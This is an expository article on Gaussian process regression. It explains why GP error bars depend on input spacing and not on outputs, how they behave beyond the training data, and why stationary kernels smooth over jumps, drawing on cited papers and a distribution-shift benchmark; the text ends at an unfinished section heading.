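# Can Gaussian process error bars warn of a jump that the training data do not show?

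## What is a Gaussian process, and what do its error bars measure?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use GPs mainly for regression, which means predicting a continuous quantity from examples. A GP regression model gives an error bar with every prediction. The method began in mining, when Danie Krige set out to estimate the distribution of gold in South Africa's Witwatersrand reef from a few boreholes. The French mathematician Georges Matheron built a general theory on Krige's work in 1960, and geostatisticians still call the method kriging. Engineers now also fit GPs to the output of slow computer simulations to predict the result of a run without waiting for it.

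A fault in the rock can make the ore change abruptly between two boreholes. An engineer would like the error bar there to warn of such a change. Whether it can depends on what the error bar measures, which we can derive with a little algebra.

### A prior over functions

In a regression problem, the analyst has n examples, each an input x paired with an output y, and wants to predict the output at other inputs. An input can be a single number or a long list. In the *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from a list of 21 joint positions, velocities and accelerations. With 44,484 training examples and 4,449 test examples, the squared error was 7.5% of the variance of the test torques for linear regression and 1.1% for an approximate Gaussian process.

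The usual assumption is that each output equals the value of some fixed function f plus random noise, y = f(x) + ε, where the noise is Gaussian, independent from one example to the next and equally strong everywhere. Linear regression uses one formula for f and estimates its coefficients. A GP model instead starts from a prior, a distribution over what f might be before any data arrive. The defining property of this prior is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve with one dimension per input. This distribution is specified by a mean for each value and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two values tend to rise and fall together. The mean is often set to zero, which *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Broderick, 2026) describes as a common software default. The covariances come from a formula called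 the kernel, which determines almost everything of interest about a GP.

A very common choice is the squared exponential kernel. For one-dimensional inputs it reads

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The amplitude a sets how far the function typically strays from its mean. Before any data are observed, the value at a given input lies within about 2a of the mean with 95% probability. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values are nearly unrelated. The correlation between the two values is 0.61 at a separation of one length scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three, so a shorter length scale gives wigglier curves. The kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the separation of the two inputs, so under the model the function is expected to be equally wiggly everywhere.

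In the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, Gramacy samples from such a prior by laying out 100 inputs between 0 and 10, computing the covariance of every pair and drawing 100 values at random from the resulting Gaussian. The values join up into a smooth curve with several bumps. Each new draw gives a different curve of the same kind, and none of them contains a jump, because this kernel produces infinitely differentiable functions.

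### From prior to prediction

Training data narrow the prior down. One could in principle draw functions from it endlessly and throw away those that disagree with the data; what remained would be a sample from the posterior, the distribution over functions after seeing the data. For Gaussians the calculation has an exact shortcut. At a new input x∗ the posterior for f(x∗) is Gaussian, with

mean = k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

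variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗.

Here y is the column of n training outputs, and K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. The noise variance is σ², and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I adds the noise variance to each output's own variance. The column k∗ holds the kernel values between x∗ and the n training inputs, and k∗∗ is the kernel value of x∗ with itself, which is a² for the squared exponential kernel. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. The posterior standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the error bar is a multiple of it, commonly two on either side of the mean for a 95% interval.

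The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is the prior variance minus a term for how much the observations reduce uncertainty about f(x∗). This term is large when training inputs lie close to x∗.

*Inference at the data's edge* (Cho, Kim and Hazlett, 2024), a guide to GPs for social scientists, illustrates the two formulas with one training point. Its observed value is −1, and its correlation with the unknown value is 0.8. With a prior variance of 1 and no noise, the mean moves from 0 to −0.8, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the observed value were +3, the mean would move to 2.4, but the standard deviation would still be 0.6.

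The same holds for any number of points. The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Rasmussen and Williams note this in passing as a property of the Gaussian distribution. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the error bar depends only on where the inputs lie. A mining engineer could draw every error bar on the map from the planned borehole positions before drilling began. Two sites with the same drilling pattern would get identical error bars, even if the ore changed gradually at one and abruptly at the other, across a fault between boreholes.

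So the error bar measures roughly how far a point is from the data, in units of the length scale. It widens where there are gaps in the data, which makes it more informative than the standard error of a linear model. As Cho and colleagues point out, that standard error grows with distance from the average of the training inputs, whether or not there are observations near the point.

### How the outputs reach the error bars

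The formulas take a, ℓ and σ as given. These are the model's hyperparameters, and in practice someone has to choose them. The usual method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training outputs, averaged over all the functions in the prior. Its logarithm is

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π,

where X stands for the training inputs and |·| for the determinant of a matrix. The first term rewards fit to the data. The second contains no outputs and penalises flexibility: a prior with a very short length scale spreads its probability over so many possible data sets that little is left for the one at hand. The third is a constant. Shortening the length scale tends to improve the first term and worsen the second. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, shows a data set that a short enough length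 scale fits almost exactly, and for which the marginal likelihood nevertheless prefers a longer one.

The settings interact, so changing the length scale also changes the fitted noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a GP with a length scale ℓ of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed ℓ at a wrong value and refitted the other settings. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005. The difference between two neighbouring outputs, which the true settings attributed to noise, now required a sharp bend in the function, and the error bars widened rapidly away from every point. With ℓ = 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the fit became a slowly varying curve with heavy scatter around it. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either alternative.

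Outputs affect the error bars of a standard GP only through this fitting. Gramacy demonstrates this with eight evenly spaced points on a sine wave. He first fits a GP with a fixed amplitude of 1, which works well. Then he multiplies the outputs by five and changes nothing else. The mean still follows the curve almost perfectly, but the error bars are exactly as wide as before, and the true curve runs well outside them near the ends of the range. When he estimates the amplitude from the outputs instead, he gets about 2.7, and the problem largely goes away.

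The repair multiplied every error bar by 2.7, both at the ends of the wave and in the middle. The length scale and noise level are also single numbers for the whole input space. The outputs can therefore make the error bars wider or narrower overall, or make them widen faster between points, but under a stationary kernel they cannot make the error bars wider in one stretch than in another with the same spacing of inputs.

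Maximising also has a drawback. Using only the best-fitting hyperparameters treats them as known, so the error bars leave out any uncertainty about them. This may hardly matter with plenty of data, but it might with eight points. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, contrasts maximising with integrating over the hyperparameters, which means averaging the predictions over all plausible settings.

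### The function, the noise and coverage

The variance above is for the underlying function, f(x∗). A range for the next measurement must also include the noise variance σ². Cho and colleagues compare the two quantities to the standard error of a fitted curve and the predictive interval for a new case. After a hundred measurements at the same input, the uncertainty about the function there is at most about a tenth of the noise standard deviation, but the next measurement will be as noisy as before. How much of the variation in the data is noise must itself be estimated. When Gramacy added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to his larger sine wave and took two measurements at each of the eight inputs, the fitted noise standard deviation was 1.24.

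A jump is a feature of the function, not of the measurement noise. If the measurements are noisy enough, the interval for a new observation may happen to contain the function's values beyond a small jump, but it would be just as wide without the jump.

The standard way to judge error bars is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Intervals with a nominal level of 95% should contain the truth about 95% of the time. A GP's intervals do so by construction, on average over many true functions, if those functions are drawn from the prior with the right kernel and hyperparameters. When the true function violates the model's assumptions, the model is misspecified, and its coverage has to be checked by theory or experiment. A misspecified GP can still have better coverage than the alternatives. Cho and colleagues ran simulations that estimated the effect of a treatment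 where treated and untreated people had few characteristics in common. The GP's intervals had correct coverage, while those from linear regression and from a popular method based on decision trees failed badly.

Coverage is an average, though, so it can hide a local failure. Suppose a model's 95% intervals contain the true function along 97% of the input range and miss it entirely in the 3% next to a jump. Their coverage is 97%, which is higher than the nominal 95%.

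### Four kinds of break

How well a GP's error bars can warn of a break depends on where the break lies relative to the training data, so we give four situations separate names.

- A seen jump is a discontinuity with training points close by on both sides. A post office charges one price for parcels up to 2 kg and a higher price above that, and the records include parcels of 1.9 kg and 2.1 kg.
- A gap jump is a discontinuity in a stretch between training inputs that no training point sampled. A heat pump switches on an electric backup heater when the temperature outside drops below −5 °C. The householder has meter readings from mild days and from one cold snap at −15 °C, and none from the temperatures between.
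- A jump beyond the range is a discontinuity at inputs outside the region that the training inputs cover. Journey times on a ring road creep up as traffic grows, until the road nears capacity and a few more cars bring it almost to a halt. Records from quiet months stop short of that point.
- A changed function is the case where familiar inputs now give different outputs, because time or an unrecorded variable has changed the relation. An ice-cream kiosk predicts its sales from the temperature. A rival opens across the street, and a day at 25 °C brings in half of what it used to.

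Traffic on the ring road slows over a small range of flow, so the change is not strictly a discontinuity. This matters little for a model whose length scale is much longer than that range.

Social scientists deliberately study two of these situations. In a regression discontinuity study, the outcome may jump at a known cut-off, such as the exam mark that earns a scholarship, and the analyst fits a separate model on each side. In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a model to the period before an event and extends it past the event to see how far the outcomes depart from its predictions. Cho and colleagues recommend GPs for both. But in both designs the analyst already knows where to look for the break, and the error bar only needs to describe the uncertainty on either side of it.

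Depending on the model's inputs, a change in the function can also appear as a jump outside the training range. If the kiosk's model uses the date as well as the temperature, every future day lies outside the range of training dates, and the rival's arrival causes a jump after the last of those dates.

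## What does a Gaussian process say where it has no data?

Far from the training data, the prediction of a GP whose kernel decays with distance returns to the prior mean, and the error bar widens until it reaches the width it had before any data arrived. This is the main reason people use GPs to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (2026), for example, describes GPs as inherently able to detect such inputs by their distance from the training data. But how soon the error bar widens depends on the kernel, and analysts usually fit the kernel's settings to the training data.

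### The return to the prior

Take a single training point with output y, no measurement noise, a prior mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel with amplitude 1. At a distance d from that point, the covariance with the training output is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and the formulas for the posterior reduce to

mean = y exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

The 2 disappears from the second exponent because the variance formula squares the covariance. At the training point, the mean is y and the variance is 0. As d grows, both exponentials shrink towards zero, so the mean approaches 0 and the variance approaches 1, their values in the prior.

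| Distance d | Share of y left in the mean, ℓ = 1 | Standard deviation, ℓ = 1 | Share of y left in the mean, ℓ = 3 | Standard deviation, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The values depend only on the ratio d/ℓ, so those for ℓ = 3 at distances 3 and 6 are the same as those for ℓ = 1 at distances 1 and 2. Close to the training point, the standard deviation is roughly d/ℓ, so tripling the length scale cuts the error bar there to about a third.

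The same argument holds with many training points. Every kernel value between the new input and the training inputs shrinks with distance, so the weighted sum of outputs goes to zero, and so does the amount that the data subtract from the prior variance. That amount is never negative, so the posterior standard deviation cannot exceed the amplitude a. The error bar is as wide at a hundred length scales from the data as it is at three. If the function rises to 5a above its prior mean anywhere in this region, a 95% interval misses it, because the interval extends only about 2a on either side of the mean.

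The analyst usually sets this ceiling from the training outputs as well. Cho and colleagues rescale the outputs to a variance of 1 instead of fitting an amplitude. They note that the outputs may vary by a different amount in the region to be predicted, and that fitting the amplitude would have the same problem. Suppose that journeys on the ring road average 21 minutes in the quiet months, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. After this rescaling, the 95% interval for the underlying journey time can never be wider than about 19 to 23 minutes at any level of traffic, even in a jam where a journey might take 50 minutes.

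### Comparison with other error bars

A GP's error bars have an upper limit, but they can still be better than the alternatives. Cho and colleagues fitted a quadratic regression, kernel regularised least squares and a GP to data with inputs between −3 and 1, then extended the fits to 3. The quadratic regression's standard errors describe the uncertainty about its coefficients and assume that the true curve is a parabola. Kernel regularised least squares uses a kernel to fit a flexible curve and penalises complicated ones. Its fitted curve is identical to the GP's posterior mean, even beyond the data, but its standard errors come from the fitted coefficients and the residuals, so they assume that the fitted model is correct. The GP's error bars, by contrast, allow for other curves that would have fitted the training data about as well.

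The same authors simulated treatment effects and found that the GP had better coverage than its rivals. The treated people had inputs between −3 and 1 and the untreated between −2 and 3, so estimating the effect at either end required extrapolating for one of the two groups. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the GP's 95% intervals lengthened so much at the ends that their coverage there rose above 95%, while the tree-based method's intervals had nearly the same length everywhere.

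These simulations suited the GP, however, because each true function was a sum of ten smooth bumps of equal width, scattered over the whole range, and the GP's kernel had the same bell shape. The function was therefore of the same kind beyond the data as within them. The over-coverage is good evidence that the error bars account for ordinary ignorance about a smooth curve, but it is no evidence about how they perform when a function starts to behave differently where the data end.

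### Calm data give narrow error bars

When a function changes only gradually over the training inputs, maximizing the marginal likelihood gives a long length scale. In the one-point example, the standard deviation at distance 1 is 0.80 for a length scale of 1 and 0.32 for a length scale of 3. Smoother training data therefore produce narrower error bars just past the edge of the data, where a jump beyond the range would first make the predictions wrong. On the ring road, months of steady journey times would give the planner a forecast with narrow error bars for slightly heavier traffic. That forecast assumes stationarity, meaning that the function varies as gradually beyond the data as within them, which is reasonable for many functions but fails for a road near capacity.

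Cho and colleagues choose the length scale from the inputs alone instead of fitting it to the outputs. They take the value that makes the covariances between training points vary the most. The length scale therefore does not grow when the outputs are smooth or shrink when they are rough.

With the squared exponential kernel, more data from the calm region can shrink the error bars just past its edge, so that they give much less warning of a jump. With ℓ still at 3, adding a second noise-free training point one unit behind the first reduces the standard deviation one unit past the edge from 0.32 to 0.14. Ten points in a row, one unit apart, reduce it to 0.008. The functions in this prior are so smooth that neighbouring values closely determine the slope, curvature and higher derivatives at the edge, which in turn closely determine the next stretch of the curve.

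Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, make this their main argument against the squared exponential, which they call the Gaussian kernel. This kernel is smooth enough to be analytic, and an analytic function is completely determined by its values in a small neighbourhood of any one point. Karvonen and Oates took a square running from −2 to 2 in both directions, placed a grid of noise-free training points in the corner between 1 and 2, and computed the variance over the rest, using a length scale of 2. The variance was essentially zero in the adjoining region between 0 and 1, which contained no data, and small over much of the remaining square.

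For comparison they used Matérn kernels, whose smoothness can be adjusted. The roughest they tried has the correlation exp(−d/ℓ) and produces continuous functions with no definable slope. With this kernel and a somewhat smoother Matérn, the variance rose quickly outside the corner. It also rises quickly in the one-dimensional example. For ℓ = 3, the roughest Matérn gives a standard deviation of 0.70 one unit past the edge, however many noise-free points lie further back, because under this kernel only the nearest one affects the prediction.

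Karvonen and Oates explain that re-estimating the length scale does not solve the problem. If the variance collapses everywhere under a fixed length scale as data accumulate in one corner, it also does so under an estimated one. Their result covers many points in a small region, and measurement noise weakens the effect because noisy neighbours reveal slopes poorly. With a fixed set of data, a GP still returns to its prior far enough from the data, but with the squared exponential kernel this can be a long way out. Without real prior information, they recommend a low-order Matérn kernel, but they point out that popular packages such as scikit-learn default to the squared exponential.

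### Kernels that extrapolate differently

Some kernels do not decay with distance. A linear kernel, b² + c²xx′, describes straight lines with an uncertain height and slope. Beyond the range of noisy data, the mean continues the fitted line and the error bar widens without limit. Under a periodic kernel, the function repeats exactly, so the error bar is as narrow any whole number of periods away from a training point as it is at the point itself.

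Other kernels, such as the Cauchy kernel, decay slowly. Its correlation is 1/(1 + d²/ℓ²), which is 0.10 at three length scales, where the squared exponential has 0.01. At ten length scales it is still 0.01, while the squared exponential is effectively zero. An observation therefore affects the mean over a much longer range. However, slow decay does not make the error bar widen quickly at the edge of the data. Karvonen and Oates show that this kernel, which they call the inverse quadratic, is also analytic and has the same weakness as the squared exponential.

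The sum of two kernels is also a kernel, so an analyst can model a trend, a seasonal cycle and local variation together. Cho and colleagues summed a linear, a periodic and a squared exponential kernel to analyze an interrupted time series around *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the June 2008 US Supreme Court ruling that struck down the handgun ban in Washington, D.C. They used monthly background checks for handguns per 100,000 people as a proxy for sales, trained a GP on the seven years before the ruling, and forecast the following year as if the ruling had not happened.

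In Washington, the observed checks rose far above the forecast, even allowing for the extra uncertainty of extrapolation. This does not establish that the ruling caused the rise, since Barack Obama's election and inauguration fell in the same year, although the paper notes that the rise began earlier. In Vermont, many months fell inside the 95% intervals and others fell outside. The paper then extends the forecast to four years and varies the kernel. With the linear trend, many of the later observations were still surprising. The quadratic version gives a forecast that accommodates them, so one cannot call them surprising without ruling out quadratic growth.

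Seven years of monthly data were not enough to determine whether the trend was linear or quadratic, and the answer to the research question depended on which it was. Cho and colleagues conclude that such assumptions have to come from outside the data. Software can make these assumptions easy to overlook. With *gpss*, the R package for their method on CRAN, users no longer have to choose any of the three hyperparameters. This is convenient, but the defaults still contain some assumption about how the function continues.

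### Can the data choose the kernel?

Choosing a kernel by marginal likelihood or by validation on held-out examples favours good predictions near the existing data. Two kernels can predict equally well there and differ widely further out. Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023, *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*) found that learning a kernel's hyperparameters typically gives the best possible generalisation to test data like the training data, but that the same kernel can generalise poorly to out-of-distribution data.

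They tried three remedies. The first was to learn how smooth the function is, instead of fixing this through the choice of kernel, as is usual. The second was to replace the GP with a Student-t process, a similar model with fatter tails, which makes functions far from the typical ones less improbable. The third was deep kernel learning, which makes the kernel more flexible by using a neural network to transform the inputs before the kernel compares them. They report some evidence in favour of the first two and none for the third. Coker's (2023) dissertation, *Misspecification, Nonstationarity, and Approximate Inference in Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also illustrates how a neural network with a prior over its weights can overcome a badly chosen kernel.

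Even an analyst who is sure that a function is smooth and equally wiggly everywhere has infinitely many kernels to choose from. Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice* that kernels which look interchangeable to a user can lead to different decisions, for instance about future levels of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

### A test on engineering data

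*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) is the most detailed test so far of how much this matters in practice. It compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven public data sets, at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the test examples were a random sample from the same conditions as the training data. Under soft shift, the test examples leaned towards one end of some physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped with the training data. Under hard shift, the test examples came from conditions that the training data did not include.

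| Data set | Quantity to predict | Training data | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
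| Naval | Wear of a turbine's compressor | Ship speeds up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Engines with compressor faults | Engines with compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide on a city street | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date on |

In the first five, every hard-shift prediction was an extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs looked familiar, but the function relating them to the output had changed. The authors repeated every run with five random seeds and tuned every method only on training conditions, as an engineer would have to.

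The competitors included tree models, which split the input space into boxes and predict from the training outputs in each box. Another was a deep ensemble, a set of five neural networks trained from different random starts, whose intervals widen where the networks disagree. A conformal version of the GP was also included, which resizes the GP's error bars so that they have the right coverage on held-out training data. The table gives average results over the seven data sets for six of the methods. Width is the average length of the intervals as a fraction of the output's full range.

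| Method | Coverage, same conditions | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal GP | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile random forest (trees) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantile model (trees) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| NGBoost (trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

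Among the 11 methods that always gave an interval, the two GP methods had the highest coverage under hard shift and also the widest intervals. The twelfth method made no prediction on 85% of the hard-shift examples. The GP's coverage was still only 0.70, so its intervals missed the true value 30% of the time, six times as often as they should have.

The GP averages hide large differences between data sets. The conformal GP covered 100% of the test points on the concrete data but only 32% on the yacht data. Hull resistance rises steeply above a Froude number of 0.35, and the typical method's prediction error there was 70 times as large as in the training conditions. As in the ring road example, the records stop just before the steep part. When the methods were ranked by a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, no systematic difference between any of them was detectable under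 hard shift. A test on seven data sets has little power, but the GP's higher coverage clearly came with wider intervals.

The energy data show the GP returning to its prior. Heating load rises with the glazed area, and at 40% glazing the average was 25.4 kWh/m². In one run, the quantile forest predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25% glazing, because a tree model's prediction stays constant beyond its last split. Its interval stayed the same too, and all three tree models in the table covered just 2% of the test points. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and reached 24.5. The GP's prediction turned back towards its prior mean, to 21.9, which was further off than the forest's, but its interval widened. Its intervals covered 48% of these test points on average over the five runs.

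The deep ensemble failed in a different way. Its intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the data sets, but they did not widen enough. An engineer could have used them to decide which predictions to check first. The paper did not test whether rescaling the intervals on training data would correct their coverage.

Lawal and colleagues used validation data from the training conditions to choose the GP's kernel from the squared exponential and two Matérn kernels. They conclude that the kernel chosen this way is not the one that extrapolates well. Their results support a weaker claim, because the choice was harmful on the naval data and very helpful on the energy data, and nothing in the training data indicated which it would be. On the naval data, the squared exponential covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as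 long as the output's full range and therefore useless. Validation selected a Matérn kernel in all five runs, and coverage fell from 100% to 80% for the GP and from 100% to 54% for its conformal version. On the energy data, kernel selection raised coverage from 8% to 48% for the GP and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version.

The same was true of tuning in general. Across the eight methods that the authors tuned, improvement on validation data had a rank correlation with improvement on test data of 0.33 when the test data came from the same conditions, 0.40 under soft shift, and 0.04 under hard shift. They advise engineers who expect to extrapolate to report results for several kernels rather than a single tuned one.

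On the air quality data, the GP methods came last. The models were trained to estimate carbon monoxide from a roadside device's sensor signals from spring to autumn, then tested on the device's first winter. The season and the ageing of the sensors changed what the signals meant, but at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range on any one input, so an error bar based on distance from the data would not be expected to widen much. In one run, the GP's coverage was between 69% and 74% in every month from December to March, against at least 93% on held-out hours from before the winter. On the turbofan data, where the function had also changed, the conformal GP covered 99% of the test points. But its intervals already spanned about three-quarters of the output's range on test engines from the training conditions, so they were wide enough to contain most outputs even before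 the new fault appeared.

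## Why does a Gaussian process smooth over a jump that its data do show?

The post office's price goes up at 2 kg, and its records include parcels just below and just above that weight. A GP with a standard kernel still draws a slope between the two prices, and its error bars there are no wider than between two parcels with the same price and the same gap in weight.

### Averaging across the jump

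*Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) considers a function that jumps upwards at x = 50. Training points at 35 and 55 are equally far from x = 45, so a stationary kernel gives both the same covariance with the function's value at 45, even though 55 is beyond the jump. The outputs at 35 and 55 are very different, but with fixed hyperparameters the weights in the posterior mean do not depend on the outputs. A prediction near the jump therefore mixes outputs from both sides.

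For example, suppose a function equals −1 to the left of x = 0 and 1 to the right, and a Gaussian process is fitted to six noise-free training points at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. With a squared exponential kernel, an amplitude of 1 and a length scale of 1, the posterior mean at x = 0 is 0, by symmetry. The posterior standard deviation there is 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.16 and contains neither of the function's two values.

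Adding data makes the error bar more misleading. With only the two training points nearest the jump, the standard deviation at x = 0 is 0.17, and adding the other four halves it. Those four points contain no information about where between −0.5 and 0.5 the function jumps. They reduce the uncertainty only because the model assumes the function is smooth.

### Overshoot beside the jump

The curve also ripples on either side of the slope, where the true function is flat. At x = 1, halfway between two training points with output 1, the posterior mean is 1.27, and the 95% interval runs from 1.09 to 1.44, which excludes the true value of 1. At x = 2 the mean drops to 0.86.

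The ripples come from negative weights. The prediction at x = 1 gives a weight of 0.66 to the output at 0.5 and 0.58 to the output at 1.5, but −0.20 to the output at −0.5, on the other side of the jump. Negative weights are useful for smooth functions. At the top of a smooth hump, the average of the two nearest outputs is too low, and subtracting a fraction of the outputs further out, which are lower still, brings the prediction back up. Beside a jump, the same correction causes an error, because the output at −0.5 is −1 and its negative weight adds 0.20 to a prediction that needed no correction.

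*Cleaning Images with Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), a paper on replacing bad pixels with a GP's prediction from their neighbours, plots these weights for the squared exponential kernel. The negative weights grow stronger as the amplitude increases relative to the noise, so the overshoot is most noticeable in data with little noise, such as the output of a computer simulation.

A similar effect, called the Gibbs phenomenon, occurs in Fourier series, which build a function out of sine waves. Near a jump the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. According to *Gibbs Phenomenon and Friedel Oscilations* (2026), the first overshoot settles at about 8.95% of the size of the jump. *On the Gibbs–Wilbraham Phenomenon for Sampling and Interpolatory Series* (2019) defines the same effect for methods that reconstruct a function from samples,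 which is closer to what a GP does. In the six-point example, the GP overshoots by 13% of the jump at x = 1. *GP-Recipe* (2025) introduces a special kernel to control these ripples in numerical simulations.

### One length scale for the whole function

A shorter length scale would allow a steeper slope at the jump, but it would also apply to the smooth stretches on either side.

If the six outputs were all equal, the marginal likelihood would keep rising as the length scale grew, because long length scales make flat functions more probable. With the step in the middle, it peaks at a length scale of about 0.8, which is less than the distance between neighbouring points. Raising the length scale from 1 to 2 makes the six outputs more than 10,000 times less probable, even after refitting the amplitude. When the noise level is fixed at zero, the curve has to pass through every point, so one jump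 forces a short length scale on the entire function.

A length scale short enough to follow the jump makes the curve wiggle everywhere, including where the function is flat. With ℓ = 0.3 in the same example, the mean at x = 1 falls to 0.50, halfway back to the prior mean, although the training points on both sides have output 1. The 95% interval there runs from −1.4 to 2.4, which contains the true value but is too wide to be of much use. The interval is also just as wide in the flat stretches as at the jump.

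A long length scale keeps the curve steady in the flat stretches but turns the jump into a gentle slope. *Blind hierarchical deconvolution* (2020), a paper on reconstructing signals with sharp edges, reports that a stationary GP overfits if the length scale is too short and oversmooths the edges if it is too long.

A compromise between the two can be poor in both respects. Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues (2019), in *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes*, fitted a GP to a step from −1 to 1. They used a Matérn kernel whose functions have a slope everywhere and chose its settings by maximum likelihood. The posterior mean neither captured the jump nor fit the flat regions well. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates*, fitted a GP to 100 noise-free points from a function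 with one jump, and the GP blurred the jump too.

If the analyst also fits the noise level, the length scale can stay long because the curve no longer has to pass through the points. The model treats the remaining misfit as measurement noise. Most of this misfit is near the jump, but the usual model has a single noise level for all inputs, so the interval for a new measurement widens everywhere, even where the measurements are exact.

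### A sine wave with a raised section

Flowers and colleagues illustrate this last outcome with a function that equals sin(x), except between x = 50 and x = 70, where it is 10 units higher. They chose 100 training inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, a random method that spreads them evenly over the range. They then fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel to the noise-free outputs, using standard software with default settings.

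The fitted curve smoothed over both jumps and missed the sine wave altogether. The GP treated the sine wave as noise and overestimated the variance. The error bars had the same width throughout because the inputs were evenly spread and the kernel was stationary. Someone looking only at the error bars could not have found the two places where the predictions were worst.

The relative sizes of the sine wave and the jumps help to explain the fit. The sine wave has a standard deviation of about 0.7, while each jump is 10 units high. A curve with a length scale short enough to follow the sine wave through every point would also have to climb 10 units between two neighbouring points, which is very improbable under a smooth prior. Treating the sine wave as noise lowers the probability of the data much less, and the higher noise level also makes the misfit around the jumps less improbable. Two jumps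 can therefore make the model miss a pattern that runs through the whole data set.

The data contained enough information to recover the sine wave. When Flowers and colleagues made each prediction with a GP fitted only to the 25 nearest training points, the curve followed the sine wave below x = 40 and above x = 80, with much narrower error bars than the ordinary GP's. Between 40 and 80, many predictions still drew on points from across a jump, and there the local fit was inaccurate and its error bars were wider than the ordinary GP's. Wider error bars near a jump improve on uniform ones, but they arise because the jump is in the data. Some of the 25 neighbours have outputs around 0 and others around 10, and the fit has to account for the difference.

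Even a smaller neighbourhood may include points from both sides of a jump. On a two-dimensional test surface whose values cluster around 0.2 and 0.8, the same authors let the number of neighbours vary from place to place, with a minimum of 12. Close to the boundary between the two levels, some neighbourhoods still included points from the wrong side. The predictions there were weighted averages of the two levels and fell between 0.4 and 0.6, where the surface has no values.

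### What averaging costs

The loss of accuracy can be calculated for a moving average, which is a simpler method than a GP. Suppose a function on an interval of length 1 is flat except for one jump of size J. An analyst has n evenly spaced measurements of it, with noise of standard deviation σ, and estimates the function at each x by averaging the measurements in a window of width h centred on x. The width h has a role similar to that of the length scale in a GP.

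The window contains about nh outputs, so averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²/(nh). Near the jump, the window contains outputs from both sides. This happens along a stretch of width h, where the estimate can be wrong by an amount comparable to J, which adds roughly hJ² to the average squared error over the interval. In total,

squared error ≈ hJ² + σ²/(nh).

A wider window lowers the second term and raises the first. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at h = σ/(J√n), where it comes to

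minimum squared error ≈ 2Jσ/√n.

The term hJ² is too large, because the estimate is off by J/2 right at the jump and by less further away. The exact value is hJ²/12. This lowers the minimum to 2Jσ/√(12n), which still shrinks only as 1/√n.

An analyst who knew where the jump was could average the outputs on each side separately. The squared error over the whole interval would then be 2σ²/n, wherever the jump lay. The table compares the methods for J = 2 and σ = 1.

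| Measurements n | Moving average, rough formula | Moving average, exact constant | Two flat pieces, known break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.00125 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.0058 | 0.00005 |

With 400 measurements, the rough formula puts the moving average's error at 40 times that of the two flat pieces, which allow for a jump. The exact constant puts it at about 12 times. With 40,000 measurements, the exact ratio grows to about 115, because halving the error takes four times as much data for the moving average but only twice as much for the two flat pieces.

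### Bounds for all linear estimators

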